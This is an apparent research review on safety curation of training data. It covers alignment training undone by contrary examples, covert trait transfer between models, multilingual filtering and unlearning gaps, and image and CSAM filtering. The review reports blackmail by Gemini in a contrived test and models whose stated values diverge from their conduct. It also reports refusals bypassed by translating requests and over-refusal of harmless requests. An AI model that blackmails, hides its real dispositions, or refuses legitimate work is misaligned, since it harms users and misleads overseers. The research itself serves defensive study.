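Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when later training opposes earlier training. They invented a world of sea trade in which a model assigns crews to voyages. The model can follow either a charter with egalitarian rules or the lowest price. A model with 110 billion parameters was first trained on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the price favored the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted,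 it followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the second step, but this time 164 of the assignments (2%) favored the cheaper crew over the charter's choice. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

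The documents did raise compliance with two rules that the later examples never demonstrated, from 19% to 53%. These results come mostly from single training runs in one invented setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading companies have better methods. Still, the 2% result should concern any team that relies on documents about good conduct, because real post-training data will contain examples that contradict those documents.

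### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait by training on another model's seemingly unrelated output, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the remaining answers, without the instruction. When asked for its favorite animal, the student now says "cat" more often.

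The strict filter in the original experiments removed 23% to 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). But lists of numbers contain nothing about cats for a content filter to detect.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal states in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student with nearly the same weights can match those numbers by shifting its own states in the same direction, which also affects its answers about animals. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher as it generated the numbers, the effect almost disappeared. When they added the direction to the teacher without any instruction, the student still picked up the trait. This would also explain why, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text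 Optimization* (2026) notes, the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, and in 13% without it. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, and it vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. That is reassuring because pretraining changes all the weights, but their experiments covered only fine-tuning of small open models.

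Ordinary prose can also pass traits from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a small model with a hidden preference faithfully paraphrased unrelated text, and a copy of the model then trained on the paraphrases. Of the five preferences tested, two transferred strongly despite several filters. A model that rewrites training data for safety may therefore add traits of its own to each page. The risk is probably lower when the new model starts from scratch and shares no ancestor with the rewriter.

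*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student without writing any of the training text. The student trains only on its own outputs, and the trait passes through the scores the teacher gives them. Developers who use models to score training examples may therefore pass on unwanted traits that they couldn't detect by inspecting the text.

### Dropping bad examples, or replacing them

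Filters also fail in more ordinary ways. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI had a chance to misbehave, in situations much like those in their tests. They had first used a judge model to remove every conversation in which the AI misbehaved. This training reduced misbehavior in the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the conversations also reasoned about its ethics and values, misbehavior fell to about 3%.

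Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traced most of the safety-relevant traits in Gemini models to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), rather than to reinforcement learning. Its follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), examined particular traits of Gemini 3 Flash, which often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario.

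The team fine-tuned the base version of Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo project. Flash acquired both traits when a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the answers, but not when the answers were Olmo's originals, which came from other companies' models. Because the prompts were the same, the traits must have come mostly from the answers.

Next, the team looked for the answers responsible for each problem. For the confusion about dates, it picked out the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it used the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play.

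| What the team did with the selected prompts | Effect on the trait |
|---|---|
| Dropped them and kept Gemini's other answers | Almost none |
| Replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's | The trait disappeared |
| Kept Gemini's answers there and used Olmo's everywhere else | The trait appeared |

The first and third rows seem to conflict, because the selected answers were enough to cause the trait, yet removing them didn't eliminate it. Without those examples, the model probably generalizes from thousands of other answers by the same teacher when a date comes up, whereas replacing the examples trains it to behave differently. The team isn't sure whether the remaining answers contain milder versions of the trait or whether the model infers a whole character from them.

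Plain subliminal learning is a poor explanation here because Flash and Pro don't share starting weights. One trait, Flash's tendency to express distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, also depended more on the choice of prompts than on the teacher. The work is preliminary, and it concerns fine-tuning, where 10,000 examples can shape a model's behavior. In pretraining, the same number would be a tiny part of the corpus.

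### Corpora written by models

Developers now deliberately add model-written text to pretraining data, such as the 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining*, and web crawls pick up more by accident. For a model trained from scratch, subliminal learning in the strict sense is probably a minor risk, because the new model shares no weights with the older ones. The risk is larger when a company continues training an existing model on text from a closely related one. The transfer Google DeepMind observed doesn't need shared weights, so it could affect either kind of training.

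Mixing text from several models should dilute the behaviors of each, but not always in proportion to its share of the data. In Google DeepMind's experiments, confusion about dates rose steadily with the share of answers that came from Gemini, while blackmail appeared at a smaller share. Using Gemini's answers for 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all involving refusals, increased blackmail.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* trained each new model on the previous one's output and found that traits that reached the first student faded only slowly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a trait related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's exact trait would miss. Traits can also spread through text that is related to them. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained the original GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions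 written by a version that fine-tuning had made misaligned. The original became misaligned too, mostly in tests where it acted as an agent.

All of this evidence comes from text, and the pretraining experiments used English. It is unclear whether synthetic images or speech pass on traits in the same way. For text, the practical lesson is to test both the data and the model that writes it. If an unwanted trait turns up later, replacing that model's text is more likely to remove it than deleting the worst examples. A team can do this for documents it commissioned if it recorded which model wrote them, but web-crawled pages usually have no such record.

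## What changes when the data span many languages?

A safety pipeline built for English tends to do worse in other languages, missing more harmful text and deleting more harmless text. Wrongful deletions also do more harm in languages with few pages online, because little other text exists to replace what was deleted. Knowledge is also harder to restrict, because a model can learn a fact in one language and output it in another.

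### Why English tools don't carry over

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a large translation project, supplies lists of toxic words for 200 languages. Half of the lists have 143 entries or fewer. ETOX, a tool built on such lists, typically flags any sentence that contains a listed word. As *ReSeTOX* (2023) points out, this misses any threat or insult made of ordinary words and can raise false alarms over words that are offensive only in some contexts. For *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), native-speaking linguists checked flagged translations in seven languages. High rates of false alarms didn't depend on how much toxicity the translations contained, so a team has to check each list separately.

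Classifiers can take context into account, but they need labeled examples, which are scarce outside English. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested an English safety classifier from Nvidia on benchmarks in nine languages. Its average F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for a classifier that started from the same Llama model but was also trained on translated examples.

A team can translate non-English pages into English and run an English classifier on them, or translate English training examples and train a new classifier on the translations. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of languages with little digital text and few labeled datasets or tools. In one study, translating into English first worked better than multilingual classifiers for most such languages. In another, naively translated training examples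 made a classifier for Singapore worse.

Either way, translation loses some meaning. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) warn in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that meaning drifts most in dialects and mixed-language text, and that translation programs can add or hide toxicity. For example, an insult in local slang may come out as a harmless literal phrase. Language models also often refuse to translate harmful text, which is one reason Joshi and colleagues used Google Translate.

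Translated examples also reflect the choices of whoever collected the originals. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) translated about three-quarters of their 1.91 million training examples from an English dataset and took the rest from real conversations with chatbots. Nonviolent crime and hate were the most common harms in the English dataset, while sex crimes and sexual content were most common in the conversations. Some of that difference comes from how people use chatbots rather than from language, but a classifier trained only on the translations would have had fewer examples of the harms that users actually bring up.

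### Whose idea of harm?

People disagree about harm even when they share a language. For each of 16 languages, Kumar and colleagues had three speakers label each of 50 texts as harmful or safe. The speakers' agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The majority label for an English text almost always matched the one for its translation (0.94 on the same scale), so the translations had mostly kept the original meaning, and the disagreement was mainly between people reading the same text.

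Differences between societies add to this. Dan and colleagues note that an expression can be offensive in one community but harmless in another, or reclaimed there by the group it once insulted. One language can also span several societies, so a single rule for Spanish has to serve both Mexico and Spain.

Joshi and colleagues tried to adapt their English examples to other cultures before translating them. A request for help robbing a house stays as it is, but a joke about one ethnic group becomes a joke about a group familiar in the target country. Four models then label the new version, and the team keeps it only if the majority label matches the original. This keeps the labels consistent but discards the most informative cases, in which something acceptable in one society is offensive in another. Cultural adaptation raised the average F1 only from 0.817 to 0.828.

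Some local harms have no English example to adapt. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A reviewer would need to know those products to catch the error.

### Four tools compared

The main tools differ in how many languages they cover and how much computing they need.

| Tool | Languages | Method | Speed | Reported accuracy |
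|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX | 200 | Word lists | Fast, since it only matches words | F1 of 0.19 on speech transcripts |
| Celadon | 9 | Small classifier | 100,000 texts in 5 minutes | 70% to 75%, weighted for rare scores |
| PolyGuard | 17 | Language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | Slower, except for the smallest version | Average F1 of 0.83 on eight tests |
| CultureGuard | 9 | Language model of 8 billion parameters | Slower | Average F1 of 0.84 on the same eight tests |

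Only the last two accuracy figures are comparable. The ETOX figure comes from *MuTox* (2024), which introduced a classifier that doubled the F1 to 0.38.

Celadon is the only one of the four designed for filtering pretraining data. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, built it for old books and newspapers in eight European languages and Latin. An existing classifier for web text had done badly on them, giving higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters or with words such as "army". The team had Llama 3.1 score 2 million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and four kinds of discrimination, then trained a small classifier on about 640,000 of them. On one high-end processor, Celadon could score 10 million texts in about 8 hours, compared with two weeks for Llama.

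Celadon's accuracy figures measure its agreement with Llama's scores, which the team had checked against only 15 passages scored by people. The team also warns against relying on ordinary accuracy. For example, Celadon reaches 98.5% on discrimination against disabled people largely because nearly every passage scores zero.

PolyGuard and CultureGuard have been tested more thoroughly, but they were built to moderate conversations and may do worse on web pages. PolyGuard is also weaker outside English. Its F1 on the XSafety benchmark was 0.72 in English and 0.35 in other languages. The gap was smaller on MultiJail (0.94 and 0.86).

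A classifier can sometimes handle languages it wasn't trained on. Joshi and colleagues trained versions of their classifier on two to twelve languages and tested each version on 17. Going from two training languages to four raised the F1 on their own test prompts from 0.79 to 0.84, and going from four to twelve added only another 0.01. However, the languages left out of training included Czech, Korean and Dutch, which have plenty of text online, so the result may not extend to languages with less, such as Hausa.

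Much wider coverage may be possible. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a program that represents sentences in 1,600 languages so that translations of the same sentence end up close together. In principle, a classifier trained on these representations in a few languages could score text in the rest. Someone would still have to label a sample in each language to check how well it worked.

### What a weak filter does to a small corpus

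Suppose a language has 10 million documents and 1% of them are harmful. The table compares a good filter, which catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, with a weak filter, which catches 50% and wrongly flags 10%. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Good filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 198,000 | 990,000 |
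| Precision | 31% | 5% |
| Harmful documents left | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful share of the remaining corpus | 0.10% | 0.56% |

Even the good filter removes more than two harmless documents for each harmful one, because harmless documents are 99 times as common. The weak filter removes about 20 harmless documents for each harmful one, and the corpus it leaves is still more than five times as harmful as the one the good filter leaves.

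Such losses matter less for languages with a lot of text. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, reports 699 million Russian documents in FineWeb2, a public web corpus, but only 15 million in Bengali. If a filter wrongly removed 10% of each, Russian would still have about 630 million documents, while Bengali would have fewer than 14 million. The team would then have to repeat some Bengali documents or add translations to reach its planned amount of training.

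The losses are also unlikely to be spread evenly across topics. Suppose health pages make up 2% of the harmless documents, or 198,000, and the weak filter flags half of them because they mention drugs or sex. The language then loses 99,000 health pages, even though the overall false alarm rate is only 10%.

A team with only a weak filter could send the documents it flags to a slower model for checking instead of deleting them. At Llama's speed in the Celadon tests, checking the 1.04 million flagged documents would take about 36 hours on one processor. This would save many harmless pages if the slower model understood the language well, but it wouldn't recover the 50,000 harmful documents that the first filter missed. Leaving the corpus unfiltered might do less damage than a weak filter when the target is mild profanity, and a filter that misses half of the weapons instructions gives little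 protection against them.

### Dialects and minorities

English-language filters have a history of removing minorities' speech. Early audits, which Arnett and colleagues summarize, found that blocking pornography also removed some LGBTQ text and some text in African American English. One of these audits, from 2021, examined C4, the web corpus used in the 4chan experiments. C4's makers had deleted every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Such words can be harmless in context. Arnett and colleagues found that one listed word always referred to female dogs or other animals in a collection of old newspapers.

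In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured the effect of seven filters on English web pages from 2024. They counted mentions of people with entries in Wikidata, an open database, and grouped the people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

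| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's obscenity list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Small toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages recommended on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

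The researchers' conclusion that filtering affects women most is true of the obscenity list and most of the toxicity classifiers, but not of the two quality filters (the last two rows), which removed a larger share of the mentions of men and far more text overall. Women made up only 21% of the mentions before filtering. Perspective, a toxicity classifier developed at Google, removed almost equal shares of each group's mentions, so the disparity isn't inevitable. The audit covers only people notable enough for a database and doesn't measure the loss of dialect.

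The 2026 surveys treat over-removal as an unsolved problem. Dan and colleagues list local idioms, reclaimed slurs and dialect among the things multilingual filters can misclassify, and describe attempts to design filters that avoid this. The losses are probably worse in languages with weaker classifiers, but all the measurements above come from English.

Arnett and colleagues kept most borderline text, partly because digitized historical text is scarce. They left passages with low toxicity scores unchanged and had Llama add warnings to mildly toxic passages and rewrite the most toxic ones. They translated Llama's instructions so that it would write each warning in the language of the passage. English warnings would have added to the surplus of English text and associated content moderation with English.

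### Does removed knowledge return in another language?

Suppose a team removes every English document on a dangerous subject from a multilingual corpus but misses the Russian ones. A model trained on that corpus might still answer questions about the subject in English. No published experiment seems to have tested a pretraining filter in this way. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, trained its models only on English text. The closest evidence comes from experiments with fine-tuning and unlearning.

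In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on facts in one language, many of them about invented authors, and then tested the models in 173 other languages. When the question and answer were both in the training language, the probability the models gave to the right answer rose by 0.82 on average. It rose by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were. The models were much better at handling questions in another language than at answering in it. Their weakness at answering in other languages gives little protection, because a user can ask for the answer in the original language and translate it.

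The researchers then used three unlearning methods to remove the facts in the language of training. All three removed at least 97% of what the models had gained in that language, but results in the other languages varied widely. With a method called RMU, only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal, and in the worst language three-quarters of the gain remained. With GradDiff, 71% did, but on average GradDiff pushed the right answers below the level of a model that had never learned the facts, which suggests that it was doing broader damage.

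Even within one language, a model can unlearn a fact in one alphabet and still recall it in another. The team used Hindi questions in Latin letters to make a model unlearn one fact, and the probability of the right answer to those questions fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. When the same question was in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

Studies disagree about whether unlearning transfers better from English to other languages or from other languages to English. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), unlearning facts in English left almost no access to them in Bengali (a score of 0.009), but unlearning them in Bengali left much more access in English (0.519). *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found nearly the opposite for French: unlearning in French affected English more than unlearning in English affected French. The models, methods and facts differed,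 so neither result supports a general rule that unlearning in English is enough. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) tested eight languages and found, for each one, facts that the model could no longer give in that language but could still give in languages the unlearning hadn't covered.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A model seems to convert questions in different languages into a shared internal representation, even when it can't write a good answer in the language of the question. Unlearning in one language tended to affect another more when the two shared knowledge better in this way, though the correlation was moderate (0.50).

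A pretraining filter avoids this problem only if it removes a fact in every language. If models share knowledge between languages, a model could learn the fact from documents the filter missed in one language and use it in the others. For weapons-related science, a team should therefore measure its filter's recall in every language with a substantial technical literature, including Russian and Chinese. Skow and colleagues also found that those two were among the languages in which the facts they tested were hardest to remove.

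Covering more languages has different drawbacks for each method. Unlearning in every language did more damage to the models' other knowledge, so Skow and colleagues developed a way to choose a few languages where unlearning spreads furthest to the others. It left 8% to 27% less of the targeted knowledge in the remaining languages than their standard way of choosing. For a filter, each additional language mainly requires more labeling, though the filter can also delete harmless text by mistake.

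### Weaker refusals outside English

Refusal training only partly carries over to other languages. In a 2023 experiment that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages led GPT-4 to comply 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

More recent models do better, but the gap hasn't closed. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models in 60 languages. The researchers started with 200 harmful requests in English, translated reworded versions, and made further versions with local references, such as an extremist group from the country in question. The table shows how often each model complied with the harmful requests and how often it refused similar but harmless ones.

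| Model | English original | Translated | With local references | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

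Olmo is the clearest warning against testing only in English, because it had no failures on the English originals. Llama and Gemma were weaker in English. But on a second set of 500 requests, Gemma complied more often after translation (3.2%, up from 0.8%), as did Olmo and the older Apertus models. The comparison changes the wording as well as the language, so translation may not explain the whole difference.

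Models that comply with few harmful requests can also be less useful. GPT-OSS complied with almost no harmful requests but refused nearly a third of the harmless ones. That figure may be too high, because safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time.

Joshi and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025 and also found large differences between models. Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano, with its reasoning turned off, answered unsafely 3% of the time in English and 33% in other languages. For Google's Gemma 2 27B, the rates were 3% and 4%. Both studies tested open models, so they don't show how the strongest commercial systems behave.

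### What multilingual safety data can do

Neuwinger and colleagues also created training data, using a method that keeps models from refusing to translate harmful text. A model first replaces the harmful words in an English request with placeholders such as "illicit substance". It translates this template, then replaces the placeholders with either harmful or harmless terms in the target language. Training on the harmless versions gives a model practice at answering safe requests that resemble dangerous ones.

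The team fine-tuned several chat models on refusals and harmless answers, then trained them further with DPO. The attack success rate on the multilingual version of the 200 requests fell from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.5% to 2.9% for the smaller Olmo 3. The improvement was nearly as large in languages missing from the training data, so developers may not need examples in every language.

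After training, Olmo refused 19.8% of harmless requests, up from 2.7%, and Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. The team thinks a better mix of general training data might have protected the mathematics score. The gains were largest on tests the team generated with the same method as the training data. On an independent multilingual test of toxic writing, two of the four chat models improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

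Local references were useful mainly for variety. They made most of the models less likely to comply, perhaps because a named extremist group makes the danger more obvious. But of the underlying requests that succeeded with at least one of general terms or local references, fewer than half succeeded with both. A team that trained or tested only on translations would therefore miss some failures.

Companies can accidentally undo multilingual safety training, just as they can with English-only training. Dan and colleagues cite one study in which fine-tuning on toxic text in one language weakened safety in others, and another in which harmless training in a new low-resource language weakened refusals. This is a problem for anyone who adapts an existing model to an underserved language.

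Choosing the fine-tuning data carefully reduces the damage. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) scored fine-tuning examples for risk by comparing a model's internal states for each one with its states for known safe and unsafe answers. Some layers of the model were informative in many languages, while others mattered mainly for one or two, such as Japanese and Korean. The team then trained four models on the 20% of examples with the lowest risk scores. The models gave about 60% fewer harmful answers than after training on a random selection. For one of the four, scoring with a single layer worked just as well. The method needs a model that already has safety training, and nobody has shown that it works for a pretraining corpus.

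### Curating each language separately

DatologyAI's ÜberWeb project is the most detailed public test of language-specific curation in pretraining. For each of 13 languages, the company chose or trained suitable models to filter documents, group similar ones and rephrase text. It then trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one other language.

Improving only the English half of the data raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9%, relative to a corpus without the company's curation. Improving both halves raised them by 16.9%. Better data in the other language also raised English scores by 1.2%. The baseline was a filtered public corpus, so these gains are in addition to those from ordinary cleaning.

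Adding translations of random English pages barely helped scores in Hindi, Bengali and Arabic. Translations of high-quality English pages improved scores by 5.1%, still well short of the improvement from full curation. A team that deletes too much of a small language's text therefore can't fully make up for it by translating English.

*Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* measures these quality improvements with tests of general knowledge, school science and reading comprehension, and it reports no test of harmful answers, toxicity or private information. Some of its findings may still apply to safety. Curating the English data helped Spanish, French and German about twice as much as Hindi and Arabic, and it didn't help Bengali at all. If safety filtering follows the same pattern, cleaning the English part of a corpus will do the least for the languages that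 already have the weakest filters.

A team using this approach for safety would need to test models for harmful answers as well as knowledge. A filter tuned only for reading comprehension and school science could discard a clinic's warning in Bengali because of its poor spelling and keep a well-written threat.

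## What changes when the data include images and sound?

Developers can filter images by comparing them with lists of known illegal images or by having a model judge what they show, but both methods miss a lot. Checking each part of an example separately also can't detect some harms that come from combining innocent parts, such as a picture and its caption. In the clearest controlled experiment so far, removing unsafe images from the training data made an image generator safer, but still far from safe.

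### What researchers found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the public web, each with the text that accompanied the picture. LAION, a German nonprofit, published it for research, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators. The list contains no pictures, so each team that uses it downloads its own copies.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that many hundreds of the links led to known CSAM. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The confirmed images make up about one link in 5.8 million, so a random sample of 10,000 images would almost certainly have contained none of them.

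Thiel began with links that an automatic score marked as probably explicit, and used Microsoft's PhotoDNA to compare the pictures with databases of known abuse images. One segment of the data produced 27 matches. A search for the pictures most similar to them returned 2,773 results to check, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The researchers never viewed abuse images themselves. They reported matches to the US clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), while the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed what it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

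LAION withdrew the list on December 19, 2023, but it couldn't recall the pictures other people had already downloaded. Eight months later, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from Thiel and two child protection organizations. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete whatever the new list omits. The new list also omits tens of millions of other links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links led to abuse images.

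### Matching known images

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Child protection organizations keep hashes of known abuse images, and developers can use them to check a file without looking at it. In early 2023, LAION computed hashes for its whole dataset to stop anyone from secretly swapping the picture behind a link. It could later use those hashes to check the dataset against 16.2 million hashes of known abuse material without opening any links.

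LAION used exact hashes, which change completely if anything in the file changes, so a resized copy of a listed image is missed. A perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA's, summarizes how a picture looks and gives similar codes to similar pictures. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler perceptual hash to find duplicates. The hash coped with changes in compression and size but was unreliable when someone had flipped, cropped or recolored the picture.

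LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to suspected CSAM, and estimates that more than half of those links were already dead. But that bound doesn't account for files missing from the lists used for matching. The child protection organizations' hashes produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's list. Some of those may have been unconfirmed candidates. Even so, exact matching against the organizations' lists alone would have left about half of the suspected links in place.

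Hash lists contain only pictures that someone has already reported, so developers need a classifier to find new material. LAION's classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be unsafe. Most of the known matches scored above 0.99, so LAION removed about 65 million links whose pictures scored above 0.95 and whose text contained suspicious keywords. This rule would have missed 92 suspected pictures that Thiel had reported, which scored below 0.95. A stricter version of Re-LAION lowers the threshold to 0.45 and removes about 176 million links, or 3% of the original dataset.

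Hash matching works the same way whatever the language of the caption, so unlike the keyword check, it avoids one problem from the previous section. The Canadian list matched 198 links per billion in the English part of LAION-5B and 173 per billion in the part with other languages.

### Who may search, and who must report

Developers can't test a filter for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) the way they test filters for most other harms, by collecting and labeling examples and measuring how many the filter catches. Possessing the images is a crime in the United States and many other countries, with no general exemption for AI research. Developers therefore work with hashes, adult pornography or harmless stand-ins, and have to trust that a classifier tested on those will also detect CSAM.

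US law requires platforms, cloud providers and other online companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, but not to search for it, as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) explains. Amazon does search, and told a US senator that in 2025 it detected 1,098,047 instances of possible CSAM in public web data, which it removed before training its models. In 2024, Amazon and its subsidiaries made 64,195 reports in total. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, says that all of Amazon's reports concerned hash matches to known images of real victims, not AI-generated images.

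Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, called Amazon's volume an outlier and questioned where the data had come from. The source matters because investigators can do little with a match if they don't know which website it came from. But a company that reports nothing may have clean data or may never have checked them.

A proposed US law, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would encourage more companies to screen their training data for illegal images. Senator Cornyn, one of its sponsors, says it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary screening practices and give developers who follow them limited protection from liability. The protection matters because companies that search thoroughly are the most likely to discover that they hold illegal images. The bill was still in committee in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025),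 and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in January 2027.

### Filtering in layers

Aubin and colleagues combined several imperfect checks to build MONET, an open dataset for training image generators. They started with 2.9 billion image-caption pairs. They first removed small and unattractive pictures from the two largest sources, which cut those sources from 2.8 billion pairs to about 91 million. They then added smaller sources and synthetic images and removed duplicates, which left 121.1 million pairs. Finally, they applied three safety checks to these pairs.

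1. They kept pictures from LAION only if the stricter version of Re-LAION still listed them, which removed 1.29 million.
2. They ran three detectors of explicit images and removed every picture that at least one of them flagged, which removed another 1.19 million.
3. They took a small set of explicit pictures, found the 100 nearest neighbors in the remaining data and inspected them by hand. They found nothing harmful.

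The any-detector rule in the second check favors recall. Suppose each detector misses 20% of explicit pictures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only 0.8% of the explicit pictures, but the rule would remove about 3% of the harmless ones. Real detectors are often trained on similar data and make similar mistakes, so the gain in recall is probably smaller. For MONET, the rule removed only 1% of the pool in total, so few harmless pictures were lost.

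The manual inspection is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a nearest-neighbor search finds only pictures that resemble its starting images. A search that starts from explicit images is unlikely to find an extremist poster or a bomb diagram, and the three detectors also target explicit images. Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that harmful images may remain and recommend that developers also check their models' output.

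MONET leaves out the non-English part of LAION-5B because its team considers translation a more reliable source of captions in other languages than noisy web text. But translating captions doesn't make the images more geographically diverse, and an audit of about 5 million MONET images found mostly European and North American settings.

### How a filter can remove women

Like the text filters in the previous section, image filters can remove some groups of people more than others. In 2022, OpenAI described this problem in a report on its image generator, DALL·E 2. OpenAI had trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content, and set them to catch nearly all of it because it considered teaching a model something later easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of what they removed was harmless.

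Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. An earlier OpenAI model trained on filtered data drew almost only men when prompted with "a ceo". The model trained on unfiltered data also drew more men than women, but the imbalance was smaller. OpenAI suspected that women appear in sexualized contexts on the web more often than men do, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

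OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training to correct the balance. For example, if a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, the remaining images are two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Counting each remaining dog image twice restores the balance.

OpenAI didn't have to choose the categories by hand. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the answer to calculate each image's weight:

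weight = *P*(unfiltered | image) / *P*(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI used a weak classifier that would recognize broad categories, because a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule. After weighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values.

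Reweighting can restore how often women appear, but not the variety of the pictures the filter removed. If it deleted most photographs of women swimming, extra weight on photographs of women in offices won't replace them. For the next version, DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* says this reduced the bias against generating women and left more data for training.

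OpenAI also removed near-duplicate images, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset. Before that, the model had copied a training image in a few hundred of 50,000 tests, and afterward it copied none.

### When harmless parts combine

A photograph of a crowded refugee boat is ordinary news, and "taking out the trash" is an ordinary phrase, but using the phrase as a caption for the photograph is dehumanizing. Filters that check images and text separately would pass both.

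Checking both the image and the caption is still worthwhile. *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) examined the data for LLaVA, an open vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. A pair of models flagged 7,111 images, and a text classifier flagged 892 captions. Together they identified 7,531 unique images, 420 of which only the caption check caught. But separate checks can't catch a harmful pair when neither the image nor the caption looks suspicious on its own.

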